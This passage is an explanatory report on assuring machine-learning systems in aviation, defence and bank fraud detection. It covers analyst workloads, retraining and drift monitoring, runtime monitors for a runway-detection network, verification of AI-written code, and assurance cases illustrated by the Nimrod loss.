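At 51 seconds a case, an analyst who reviews for seven hours a day gets through about 490 cases. The bank in the earlier example flags 57,950 payments a day, which would take nearly 120 analysts. The merchant in the experiment left roughly 15% of its transactions in the uncertain band, and a bank that did the same with ten million payments a day would need about 3,000 analysts. If an attack doubles the number of alerts, the 120 analysts must either halve the time they spend on each one or leave half unread, so their performance on a quiet day is weak evidence of their value during the attack.

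A bank can make better use of its analysts by choosing who gets which case. Suppose Anna would judge case 1 correctly with 95% probability and case 2 with 90%, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If the bank gives case 1 to Anna because she is better at it, Ben gets case 2, and they will get 1.55 cases right on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) automates this choice. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. A solver then divides a batch of cases among the analysts and the fraud model, keeping within each person's workload and weighting missed frauds and false alarms by their cost. Across a range of tests, this reduced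 the average cost of errors by 8.4% compared with other methods.

The human decisions in this study were simulated. Nine artificial analysts judged synthetic applications for bank accounts, and the program created their mistakes by flipping correct answers with a probability that depended on the application and on a model's fraud score, which real analysts may also see. Unlike real analysts, simulated ones don't get tired or rush when the queue grows. *FiFAR* (2023), a data set of simulated fraud analysts for this kind of research, warns that they can't replace real ones and that a working system would need to learn from real decisions. The experiment also gave the model and each analyst about a tenth of the cases, so a bank can't use it to decide how much work to leave to people. The results support the routing method, but a bank would still have to find out whether its own analysts' mistakes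 are predictable enough for the method to help.

### What a customer's appeal can do

The customer knows best whether a payment is genuine and immediately recognises a false decline as a mistake, but can act only after the refusal and has no authority to reverse it. An appeal can unblock the card or let a second attempt through, but it can't undo the consequences of the delay, such as a missed train.

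Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the revenue a merchant loses when a sale is wrongly refused. They assumed that half of these sales are lost, and that one refused customer in ten takes away future business worth three times the purchase. A false decline of €100 then costs the merchant €80 in revenue on average. A quick appeal might recover some of this, but only from customers who appeal. Others pay with another card or go to another shop, and the bank may never learn that it was wrong. The bank therefore can't assume that few appeals mean few false declines.

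Asking the customer for proof of identity before deciding can prevent a false decline, because the customer's knowledge can then inform the decision. An appeal comes after the decline, so the assurance argument should count it only as a way to limit the harm.

### The case for keeping people in the system

EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It asks for a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, a question on which the simulator test of MCAS would have failed.

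The opposing argument is that people handle situations no designer foresaw. Hawley, though pessimistic, calls Patriot's algorithms brittle and says that ambiguous cases fall to human operators, provided they have the time and expertise. The best example is the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, when a different crew had the same faulty sensor, shaking control column and nose-down commands. After several of these commands, the crew noticed the automatic trimming, and the captain switched it off. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off for good and flew to the destination by hand. In effect he ran an experiment to find the fault, which no monitor on the aircraft could do.

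Such successes probably get less attention than they deserve, because investigators study crashes much more closely than flights that end normally. This one is known in detail only because the aircraft crashed on its next flight, when another crew faced the same fault. That crash also shows why a safety argument can't depend on such skill.

Designers can give people real authority in a system while claiming little safety credit for them. Suppose a monitor alone limits crashes to one per million hours, and the pilots save four out of five aircraft that it fails to protect. If the designers credit only the monitor, they claim a rate of one crash per million hours, although the true rate is one per five million. If someone later removed the cockpit and kept the same monitor, the aircraft would still meet the claimed rate but would crash five times as often as before.

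## How does approval survive updates and changing conditions?

An authority approves one version of a system for stated conditions, and both can change soon afterwards. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore argues that a single certification before release suits such systems poorly. Evidence can lose its validity in three ways:

| Change | Combat aircraft | Card payments |
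|---|---|---|
| The software changes | A team retrains the AI pilot to counter a new missile | The bank installs a retrained fraud model |
| The world changes | A squadron moves from desert to snow-covered mountains | Christmas shopping changes what customers buy and how often |
| An adversary adapts | Opponents learn at what distance the AI pilot breaks off an attack | Fraudsters switch from electronics to gift cards |

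Developers decide when to change the software, so they can review the evidence before releasing it. Outside conditions can change without notice, so someone has to detect those changes during operation. Adversaries are the hardest to deal with, because they look for conditions that the evidence doesn't cover and may try to look normal while exploiting them.

### How retraining can break what already worked

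When a programmer edits one branch of a handwritten program, reviewers can often work out which inputs reach that branch. A network offers no such boundary, because nearly every input passes through the same numbers. Suppose the team behind the small ground-warning network adds steep dives to its training data, to correct the missed warning at 60 m/s. Retraining changes two numbers in the first line and leaves the rest alone:

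```
before:  a = max(0, 1.1v − 0.9h − 0.1)
after:   a = max(0, 1.2v − 0.9h − 0.4)
```

The network now warns in the steep dive, with a score of 0.06 instead of −0.24, and it still passes the three original tests. But it no longer warns the crew when an aircraft is 30 m up and descending at 5 m/s, six seconds from the ground. The score in that case has fallen from 0.18 to zero, although the team only wanted to change the network's behaviour in steep dives.

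### What a team may reuse after a change

A change-impact analysis lists each piece of evidence, what it depends on, and whether the change affects any of those things. Suppose developers retrain the landing aid on more images of wet runways, which were already within its operational domain:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Intended function and hazard assessment | Reuse, if the aid's job and domain are the same |
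| Checks on the labels | Reuse for old images, carry out for new ones |
| Training records and validation results | Replace |
| Independent test and robustness tests | Repeat in full, including on dry runways |
| Tests on the aircraft's computer | Repeat with the new weights |
| Evidence about an independent monitor | Reuse, if its inputs, timing and limits are the same |
| Hours of service without a failure | Start again from zero |

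*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) separates verification of the trained model from verification of its copy on the aircraft. Developers who replace the computer but not the model can keep the model's test results if they show that the new copy reproduces the model exactly. Otherwise, they must repeat the tests on the new computer.

Evidence about a monitor survives retraining best when the monitor doesn't depend on how the complex function works. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no access to the controller. It calculates every state the system could reach in the next few moments and checks that a mathematical condition for safety holds in all of them. This check remains valid after the controller is retrained, as long as the calculation still covers everything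 the new controller can do. Britain's military air regulator, the MAA (2025), also emphasises architecture and says it can't yet prescribe how to resolve the differences between AI and ordinary software without architectural safeguards.

An impact analysis fails if its list of dependencies is incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often this happens by replaying 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects. The projects use a tool that reruns a step only when something on that step's list has changed. Following the lists avoided 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of changes the tool kept an old result even though the step's code or settings had changed. Evaluation steps, which produce the evidence, were the most affected. Automatically adding the code that each step imports to its list reduced these errors to 0.4% of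 changes and still avoided 81.6% of the work.

Public projects may be less careful than an aerospace company, so these rates don't apply directly to aerospace. The study also tested a release gate, a program that checks whether each piece of evidence has an authorised signature, is recent enough and belongs to the version awaiting release. The gate stopped eight of nine planted manipulations and faults. The ninth was an undeclared dependency, which no gate of this kind can catch. For a learned component, it is safest to assume that every behavioural test depends on every weight.

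### Frozen models and monthly models

Draft ED-324 covers only models that developers freeze before use, which keeps the evidence about the software stable. But operating conditions can still change, for example if an airport repaints its runway markings or installs new lights a year after approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for systems already in service remains vague or leaves the process to developers and operators.

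A bank can adapt its models to changing conditions more easily, but it has less evidence about the model in use. If it retrains its fraud model every 30 days and most disputes take 60 days to arrive, it replaces each model before it knows how well that model performed on its first day. Most of its evidence then concerns earlier models and the process that produced them. The bank can accept this because it can withdraw a bad model within minutes.

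### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

A regression test reruns old cases to check whether an update has broken anything. The results should be compared case by case, because the average can improve even when the update introduces new mistakes. If the old model is right in 9,700 of 10,000 cases and the new one in 9,800, the new one may have corrected 250 mistakes and introduced 150. The team should look at those 150, because a few may involve the most dangerous conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise warns against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score has improved. It accepts targeted tests for minor changes but suggests re-evaluating the whole system when its core behaviour or physical authority changes.

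Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss, such as the one described earlier that raised the bank's decline rate to 5%. If the bank first sends 1% of its payments to the updated model, the model handles about 700 payments in ten minutes and declines 35 of them instead of four. An engineer can then stop the release after about 30 unnecessary declines, compared with about 3,100 in the same ten minutes of a full release. But an update that misses more fraud could pass this stage, because the disputes that reveal it arrive weeks later.

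An armed service can move an updated AI pilot from simulation to one aircraft at high altitude with a safety pilot, and later to low flying and more aircraft. This protects people, but it involves too few flights to show that the failure rate is low.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Teams need to rehearse it with current data and settings, as Knight Capital's attempted repair showed. The previous version may also have become less suitable since it was replaced, for example because it cannot handle a new missile or a new kind of fraud. A pilot cannot reload the previous version during a dive, so the recovery function has to protect the aircraft until it lands.

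Frequent updates would be impractical if each one needed a full new approval. Medical regulators have tried agreeing in advance on which changes a manufacturer may make and how it must test them. Britain's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the changes and tests must be agreed first because retraining can affect a device's clinical outputs in ways that aren't immediately apparent, even when its purpose hasn't changed.

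For a fraud model, such a plan might permit monthly retraining if recall falls by no more than one percentage point and false declines don't rise in any large group of customers. The bank should compare each version with the one it originally validated as well as with the previous one. Otherwise ten updates that each lose half a point would all pass, and recall would be five points lower.

### How monitors detect drift

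Drift monitors can compare current inputs with those from development, check whether the model's scores have changed, or compare its predictions with outcomes once they are known. The first two checks are faster, but only the third shows directly whether the model is still right.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each band of scores:

```
PSI = sum over all bands of
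      (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)
```

Suppose the bank compares this month's payments with the payments used to validate the model. The bank asks for proof of identity when a payment scores above 0.55% and declines the payment when it scores above 31%.

| Fraud score | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 80% | 74% | 0.005 |
| 0.05–0.55% | 18% | 22% | 0.008 |
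| 0.55–31% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 0.013 |
| Above 31% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.001 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.027 |

A common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, while *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) used 0.25 for lending data. The PSI here is below both thresholds, even though the bank now challenges or declines 400,000 payments a day instead of 200,000. If all the movement came from the lowest band, the index would not reach 0.2 until the share of payments between 0.55% and 31% rose from 1.9% to about 12%. The bank should therefore also monitor each action directly.

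The index can also raise false alarms when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches from unchanged census data and applied the usual threshold of 0.2 with ten bands. With 50 cases a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases it did so on fewer than two days, and with 300 on none. Chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bands − 1) / batch size, which is 9/50, or 0.18, for batches of 50. A squadron that makes 50 landings a week could easily mistake this noise for drift.

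A detector that rarely raises false alarms can still miss real drift. In Singh's tests, maximum mean discrepancy hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the drift that Singh introduced on purpose. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single quantity, did better. It raised false alarms on less than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of days with strong drift.

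The bank has the opposite problem. With ten million payments a day, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. Even large shifts may be harmless. In the fraud data examined in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly in each of four later periods, but the model's performance had not dropped significantly. If the bank retrained after every such alarm, it would repeatedly discard good evidence.

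### When fraud changes and the inputs don't

The opposite case is more dangerous. Fraudsters might notice that the bank often challenges purchases of expensive electronics, and switch mostly to buying gift cards from shops the cardholder already uses.

| | Electronics | Gift cards |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day, before | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frauds among them | 1,000 (1%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Payments a day, after | 99,100 | 1,000,900 |
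| Frauds among them | 100 (0.1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Model's score throughout | 1% | 0.01% |

The PSI for this change is below 0.00001, because the mix of payments has hardly changed. The model still gives electronics a score of 1%, so the bank keeps asking those customers for proof, which stops 90% of the fraud there. The bank approves the gift cards without a check. The frauds that get through rise from about 200 a day to about 1,010.

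Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a combination of monitors on about 590,000 card transactions by introducing artificial changes. The monitors detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the link between the inputs and fraud. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, repeated the test on 1.37 million loans and found that changing only the link between inputs and outcomes did not alter the monitors' readings at all. This was inevitable because the experiment altered only the outcomes, which the monitors did not use. The studies don't show how often changes in real fraud leave the inputs unaffected, but they show that stable inputs can't prove that a model still works.

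Better statistical methods can detect smaller shifts sooner. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express adapted factory control charts to a setting where outcomes arrive late. They report better detection than earlier methods when computing power is limited. In the gift-card case, though, the inputs and scores contain almost nothing to detect.

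The bank can use early disputes to detect a problem long before it has complete figures. Two weeks after each day's payments, it can compare the number disputed so far with the number for older payments at the same age. If customers dispute 40% of missed frauds within two weeks, the count for one day's payments would jump from about 80 to about 400.

### How well do aviation monitors recognise unfamiliar images?

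A landing aid has no customers to report its mistakes, and it needs an answer during the approach. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images:

- An operational-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach.
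- An out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness, against the training images.
- A model-scope monitor checked whether values inside the network resembled those it had produced for correct detections.

The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The three monitors together rejected about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images.

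The monitors lowered the network's error rate only slightly, from 20% on all images to nearly 18% on the 59.2% they accepted. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with 9.7 for the monitors. The model-scope monitor was the most selective. On its own, it rejected only 10.6% of the images, and the network was wrong on well over a third of those. Some of the rejected images were outside the approved approach, and the first monitor should reject these even if the network is right.

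Dario and colleagues then degraded the images. With moderate blur, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, which is safe but leaves the pilot without the aid. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. They tested one small network and fairly simple monitors, so better results may follow, but a developer can't yet assume that an out-of-distribution detector will keep a landing network within its limits.

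*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a more specific check, a monitor that would discard a prediction if the network's internal features didn't include those it normally uses to locate the runway. This could catch a confident but unsupported prediction from an image that looks ordinary.

### AI-written code and the tools that produce it

AI also changes how engineers write conventional software, including the monitors meant to supervise learned components. Aviation authorities deal with software tools through tool qualification, which is evidence that users can rely on a tool's output. In September 2026, EASA said that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If a safety-related activity relies on an output without that verification, EASA's position is that the tool should be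 qualified to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention code generators. DO-178C takes much the same approach to conventional tools.

Qualifying an AI coding assistant would be difficult because its supplier may replace the underlying model several times during one aircraft project. Under DO-330, the aviation standard for tools, a changed tool needs requalification, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier work remains valid (*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, 2026). A company using the assistant would have to keep using an old version or repeat part of the qualification after each change. More specific guidance may come from outside aviation. The draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

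Many companies will therefore probably choose verification, where independence matters as much as thoroughness. Suppose an assistant writes the ground warning as `height < 10 * descent_rate`, but the height is in feet and the descent rate is in metres per second. At 300 feet and 20 m/s, the aircraft is less than five seconds from the ground, but the code compares 300 with 200 and gives no warning. If the same assistant also writes the tests, it may repeat the unit error, in which case every test will pass. An engineer who works out the expected result from the requirement would find the error.

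The company also needs to know which evidence an AI tool influenced. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes recording the model, its version, the tools and data it used, and the files it affected. If the supplier later changes the model, engineers can find the code reviews that relied on it and decide which to repeat. The approval of the requirements could still be valid.

No published study appears to measure whether independent verification is keeping pace with AI-written code in aviation or defence, but the workload is a concern. If a careful reviewer covers 200 lines an hour, the more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software that changed during the X-62A tests would take at least 500 hours to read once. If an assistant triples the amount of code, the reading time also triples. Automated tests and proofs can do some of this work, but a company that relies on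 them must justify its confidence in those tools. If reviewers fall behind and approve code they haven't properly checked, the company can no longer use the reviewers' verification as a reason not to qualify the assistant.

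## How is the evidence joined into one argument, and who checks it?

An assurance case is an argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The developers of an AI pilot, for example, may have timing measurements, flight-test reports, a proof about the safety monitor and a reviewer's signature for every line of its code. They use the assurance case to show why this evidence, taken together, is enough to let the aircraft fly.

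### Drawing an argument

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York originated in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines six main elements:

| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim, written as a full sentence | The monitor acts early enough |
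| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each step of a recovery |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Flight-test report |
| Context | Conditions and definitions | Dives of up to 30 degrees |
| Assumption | A statement the author leaves unproved | The aircraft is undamaged |
| Justification | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | Nobody can verify the AI pilot fully in advance |

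Solid arrows run from each claim to its support, and hollow arrows run to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has not yet developed.

An assumption applies to everything beneath it. In one of the standard's examples, an argument that engineers have eliminated all hazards assumes that they have identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the main claim could be false even if every smaller claim is true. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN doesn't establish that it is true.

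### The AI pilot and its height floor

Suppose that an AI pilot practises combat over hilly country and must stay at least 300 m above the ground. The top of the case might look like this:

```
Goal        The AI pilot does not take the aircraft below 300 m
            above the ground
Context     "Does not" means less than once in 100,000 flight hours
Context     160–200 m/s, dives of up to 30°, mapped terrain
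Assumption  The aircraft is undamaged
Strategy    Whatever the AI pilot commands, the monitor and the
            recovery function keep the aircraft above the floor
```

In the 30-degree dive calculated earlier, the monitor had to act about 230 m before the limit, so here it must act at about 530 m. The strategy needs six smaller claims:

| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It starts a recovery while enough height remains | Proof covering every permitted speed, dive and bank; level A development records |
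| Recovery function | It loses no more height than the monitor predicted | Flight tests from the edges of the domain, at high altitude with an imaginary floor |
| Sensors | The measured height above ground is at most 25 m too high | Altimeter calibration; comparison of the terrain map with surveys |
| Timing | At most half a second passes between measurement and pull-up | Measurements on the aircraft's own computers |
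| Operational domain | The AI pilot has control only in the permitted conditions | Tests that take the aircraft across each limit |
| Separation | The AI pilot can't change or disable the monitor | Analysis and tests of the partition between them |

None of this evidence concerns the AI pilot's skill, but the stated rate does require an estimate of how often the AI pilot heads for the floor. With the figures used earlier for an AI pilot and its monitor, dangers the monitor misses add about one violation per million hours. That is a tenth of the permitted rate, which leaves the rest for failures of the sensors, timing and recovery.

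### Two doubts that could defeat the claim

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tries to correct this with a systematic search for "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The safety case's writers record each defeater with its answer, and they can also write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists a further element, the side claim, which justifies a step in the argument. For the altimeter, a side claim might be that technicians calibrated the same model that the aircraft carries.

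One defeater for the height case is a false position. If jamming or a fault shifts the GPS position by 200 m across a 20-degree slope, the map may show the ground 73 m too low, nearly three times the allowance for all height errors. The AI pilot uses the same position, so it could fly below the floor without triggering the monitor. If this happened during low flying once in 10,000 hours, it alone would exceed the permitted rate tenfold.

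A radar altimeter could resolve this doubt, because it measures the distance to the ground directly. The monitor would start a climb whenever the two heights disagreed by more than a set amount. In a steep bank the radar beam may point sideways and give too large a reading, so the team would also have to show how long the aircraft can safely fly between trustworthy readings. Alternatively, the team could narrow the claim to ground that slopes by no more than 2 degrees. The same GPS error would then add only 7 m, and the monitor could act 7 m earlier.

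Another defeater concerns timing. Engineers may have measured the half-second delay with an early AI pilot that sent few messages, and a retrained version may send so many that sensor data reach the monitor late. If the delay grows to 0.9 seconds, the aircraft falls another 40 m before it pulls up and could go that far below the floor. The team can repeat the measurement with the data link saturated. It can also add a separate timer that starts the recovery when the monitor's data are too old, which is the better solution because it still works after the next retraining.

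Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a method for expressing confidence as a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found such methods can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby expect theirs to do better because they apply it conservatively and only to arguments they have already judged sound. They accept that the values mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparison. If confidence were 90% in the sensors and 99% in the timing, the team would know to work on the sensors next, but couldn't conclude that one such aircraft in ten has bad sensors.

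### What SACE and AMLAS add

The height case does not cover what happens after the aircraft leaves its operational domain, for example by entering a 40-degree dive. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable argument that does. It starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and splits this into claims about operation inside and outside the operational domain. For operation outside the domain, developers must show that the system detects the boundary, that control passes safely across it, and that a strategy for minimising risk works beyond it.

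SACE's eight stages run from defining the operating conditions and hazardous scenarios to verifying the finished system. Black squares in its diagrams mark points where the author must justify confidence in something the argument depends on, such as the assumption that the list of hazards is complete.

Hawkins and colleagues take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Their method covers only work done before a system enters service, and it treats one system at a time. Two combat drones could each have a sound safety case and still collide, so flying them in groups requires a further argument.

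York's companion method, AMLAS, deals with the learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: the component's role in the system, its requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Many of the resulting records resemble those EASA wants for the landing aid, but AMLAS adds argument patterns that connect each record to a safety claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency-braking component for cars, lists 34 pieces of evidence.

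Paterson and colleagues consider a network that must recognise stop signs in fog. Developers add artificial fog until the network no longer meets its requirement, then argue that the fog expected in normal service is thinner than that. This argument needs evidence about both the network and the weather, and a developer who reported only test scores could easily omit the evidence about the weather.

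AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning. An AI pilot that learns by trial and error has no fixed set of examples, because the rewards developers choose influence which situations it explores. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to this kind of learning and notes that the data and training stages may therefore overlap. Its worked example is a delivery vehicle driving to a goal, a very different task from air combat.

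No method removes the need to revisit the assurance case. When hospitals began using a prostate-cancer system assessed with AMLAS, hazardous conditions emerged that nobody had identified during design, and the developers had to reconsider the hazard analysis.

### A payment case, and what a model file leaves out

For the bank in the earlier examples, a claim might be that on an ordinary day the decision engine lets through at most €300,000 of fraud and wrongly declines at most 60,000 payments. The estimates so far are €200,000 and about 50,000.

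| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missed fraud stays within its limit | Customers' disputes, counted after enough weeks; caps on the amount and number of payments |
| False declines stay within their limit | Results from the random 1% of declined payments that the bank lets through |
| Both limits hold when the score is late | Tests of the reserve rules at peak traffic |
| A faulty update can't break the limits for long | Staged release; alarm on the decline rate |

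The evidence on false declines is strong. A week of random releases puts precision at 13.8%, plus or minus one percentage point, which means about 49,400 to 50,500 false declines a day. The evidence on fraud has a defeater, because customers may not notice every fraudulent payment. If disputes reveal 2,000 missed frauds a day but customers overlook another 1,000, losses are already at the limit.

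The bank would do better to limit its claim to disputed fraud and state the part about undisputed fraud as an assumption. It could instead phone a random sample of cardholders and ask whether they made their payments, but only about 0.02% of approved payments are fraudulent, so 10,000 calls would find around two frauds.

A bank's model file typically contains a development report, a validation report and monitoring results. Effective challenge should improve each of these, but the file may still lack a stated limit on harm and an argument that the whole engine stays within it. For example, validating the fraud score does not address false declines caused by blocking rules. An explicit argument would expose this gap, because a claim about false declines would need evidence about the rules as well as the score.

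### The Nimrod safety case

A diagram and a large budget don't guarantee a useful argument. The RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, most likely after a tank overflowed during in-flight refuelling. The fire began in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that no automatic extinguisher covered, as Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech. Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the loss partly to design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989.

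The Nimrod already had a safety case, but it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The Independent reported his finding that the company deliberately withheld the scale of the problem from the ministry. He also held the ministry's team substantially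 responsible and criticised QinetiQ for signing off work without reading BAE's reports.

The people who knew the Nimrod best could not correct the mistakes. Crews at its base didn't know the original safety case existed, and the complete version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces these details for its inspectors, along with a list of traps by the York researcher Tim Kelly. One trap is to claim in a GSN diagram that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and to refer the reader to a hazard log for the details, when the real position is more complicated. Another is the confidence people get from impressive diagrams, some of which cover an entire wall.

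Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations by his own count, and the government accepted almost all of them. They included an independent military airworthiness regulator, clearer personal responsibility for safety and more attention to ageing aircraft. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that their authors would concentrate on managing danger instead of confirming safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for these cases: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" means the people responsible for the aircraft should write the case instead of handing it to consultants. For the height floor, they would begin by listing every way the aircraft could get below 300 m.

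### An argument or a list of objectives?

DO-178C gives companies that write conventional flight software a list of objectives, 71 at level A and 26 at level D, so they don't have to devise their own argument. Regulators accept that software which meets the objectives is good enough for its level. The company knows when it has finished, and an inspector can compare applicants. A list also makes it harder to argue that a known flaw is acceptable just to avoid redesigning the product, a trap Kelly calls the "apologetic" safety case.

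But a list's value depends on how well it fits the system. In the height case, meeting the objectives of DO-178C would show that the monitor's code correctly applies the 25 m allowance for sensor errors, but not that 25 m is enough on a steep slope with a false GPS position. The argument exposes that question because someone has to write down why the allowance is sufficient.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) compared positions in aviation and found them divided. In a NASA study, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues considered an assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, while EASA's guidance on machine learning didn't explicitly mention assurance cases.

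The difference narrows when the technology is new. SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) sets objectives without prescribing a structure for the argument, but it uses words like "appropriate" so that it can apply to many industries. A developer still has to argue that the test data, for example, are appropriate. For the combat aircraft, it therefore makes sense to use an established list wherever one fits, such as for the monitor's code, and to write an explicit argument for the AI pilot and for how the parts work together.

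### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

No published study appears to have compared the decisions of assessors who had an assurance case with those of assessors who had the same evidence without one. Researchers at the University of York, which has done much to promote safety cases, acknowledge the problem in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*. They ask what needs safety cases serve, how they are supposed to meet those needs, and which research methods could show whether they do.

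Most existing studies report practitioners' opinions. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found assurance cases useful for communicating about safety but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. The paper also lists earlier criticisms, including confirmation bias and poor treatment of uncertainty. Another team interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case, but such interviews can't show whether the confidence was justified.

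Accident records haven't settled the question either. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the use of safety cases in regulation. Wilkinson replied, in a review on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, that published data, for example from the North Sea, don't support her criticism, and that she gave too much weight to the Nimrod. But North Sea operators adopted safety cases alongside other reforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, so accident rates there can't show the effect of safety cases alone.

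Researchers could test whether a structured argument helps assessors find flaws by planting a flaw in a file of evidence, giving the file to every assessor, and giving half of them the argument as well. If 50% of one group and 70% of the other found the flaw, the trial would need about 90 assessors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few authorities could spare 180 qualified people. Until someone runs such a trial, the best reason to write an assurance case is that it makes assumptions visible, which helps only if a capable reader then challenges them.

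### Who checks the argument?

QinetiQ was only nominally independent of BAE Systems, so using a separate company does not guarantee an independent review. The reviewer should have had no part in writing the case, and should have the knowledge to understand the technology, the time to read the evidence and the power to delay approval. The reviewer's pay and future contracts should not depend on a favourable answer. Few people outside the developer may know enough to review an AI pilot, so an authority may have to choose between a reviewer who understands the system and one with no connection to it. Appointing one of each would be better than appointing a single reviewer who only partly meets both requirements.

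The reviewer also needs the evidence itself, since a summary can hide an open hazard. Suppose a safety case refers to 200 documents, ten of which contain a serious mistake. A reviewer who reads ten documents chosen at random has a 41% chance of opening at least one of the faulty ones. Reading 50 raises the chance to 95%. Neither figure applies if the developer chooses which documents to show, or if the reviewer opens a faulty document and doesn't notice the mistake.

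Independent review is harder when a system is classified. Only people with the right clearance can read the evidence, and many of them may work for the service that wants the aircraft. Secrecy can also divide the evidence among reviewers. If one is cleared to see only the AI pilot and another only the navigation system, neither may notice that the AI pilot and the monitor rely on the same GPS position. At least one reviewer therefore needs access to the whole case and should report to someone outside the programme.

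A supplier may withhold a network's weights and training data as trade secrets. The buyer can still test the network on images the supplier has never seen, which guards against a network tuned to known tests. But those tests won't reveal a labelling mistake that the buyer shares with the supplier, such as the misplaced runway threshold described earlier. Inspecting the supplier's labelling instructions might reveal such a mistake.

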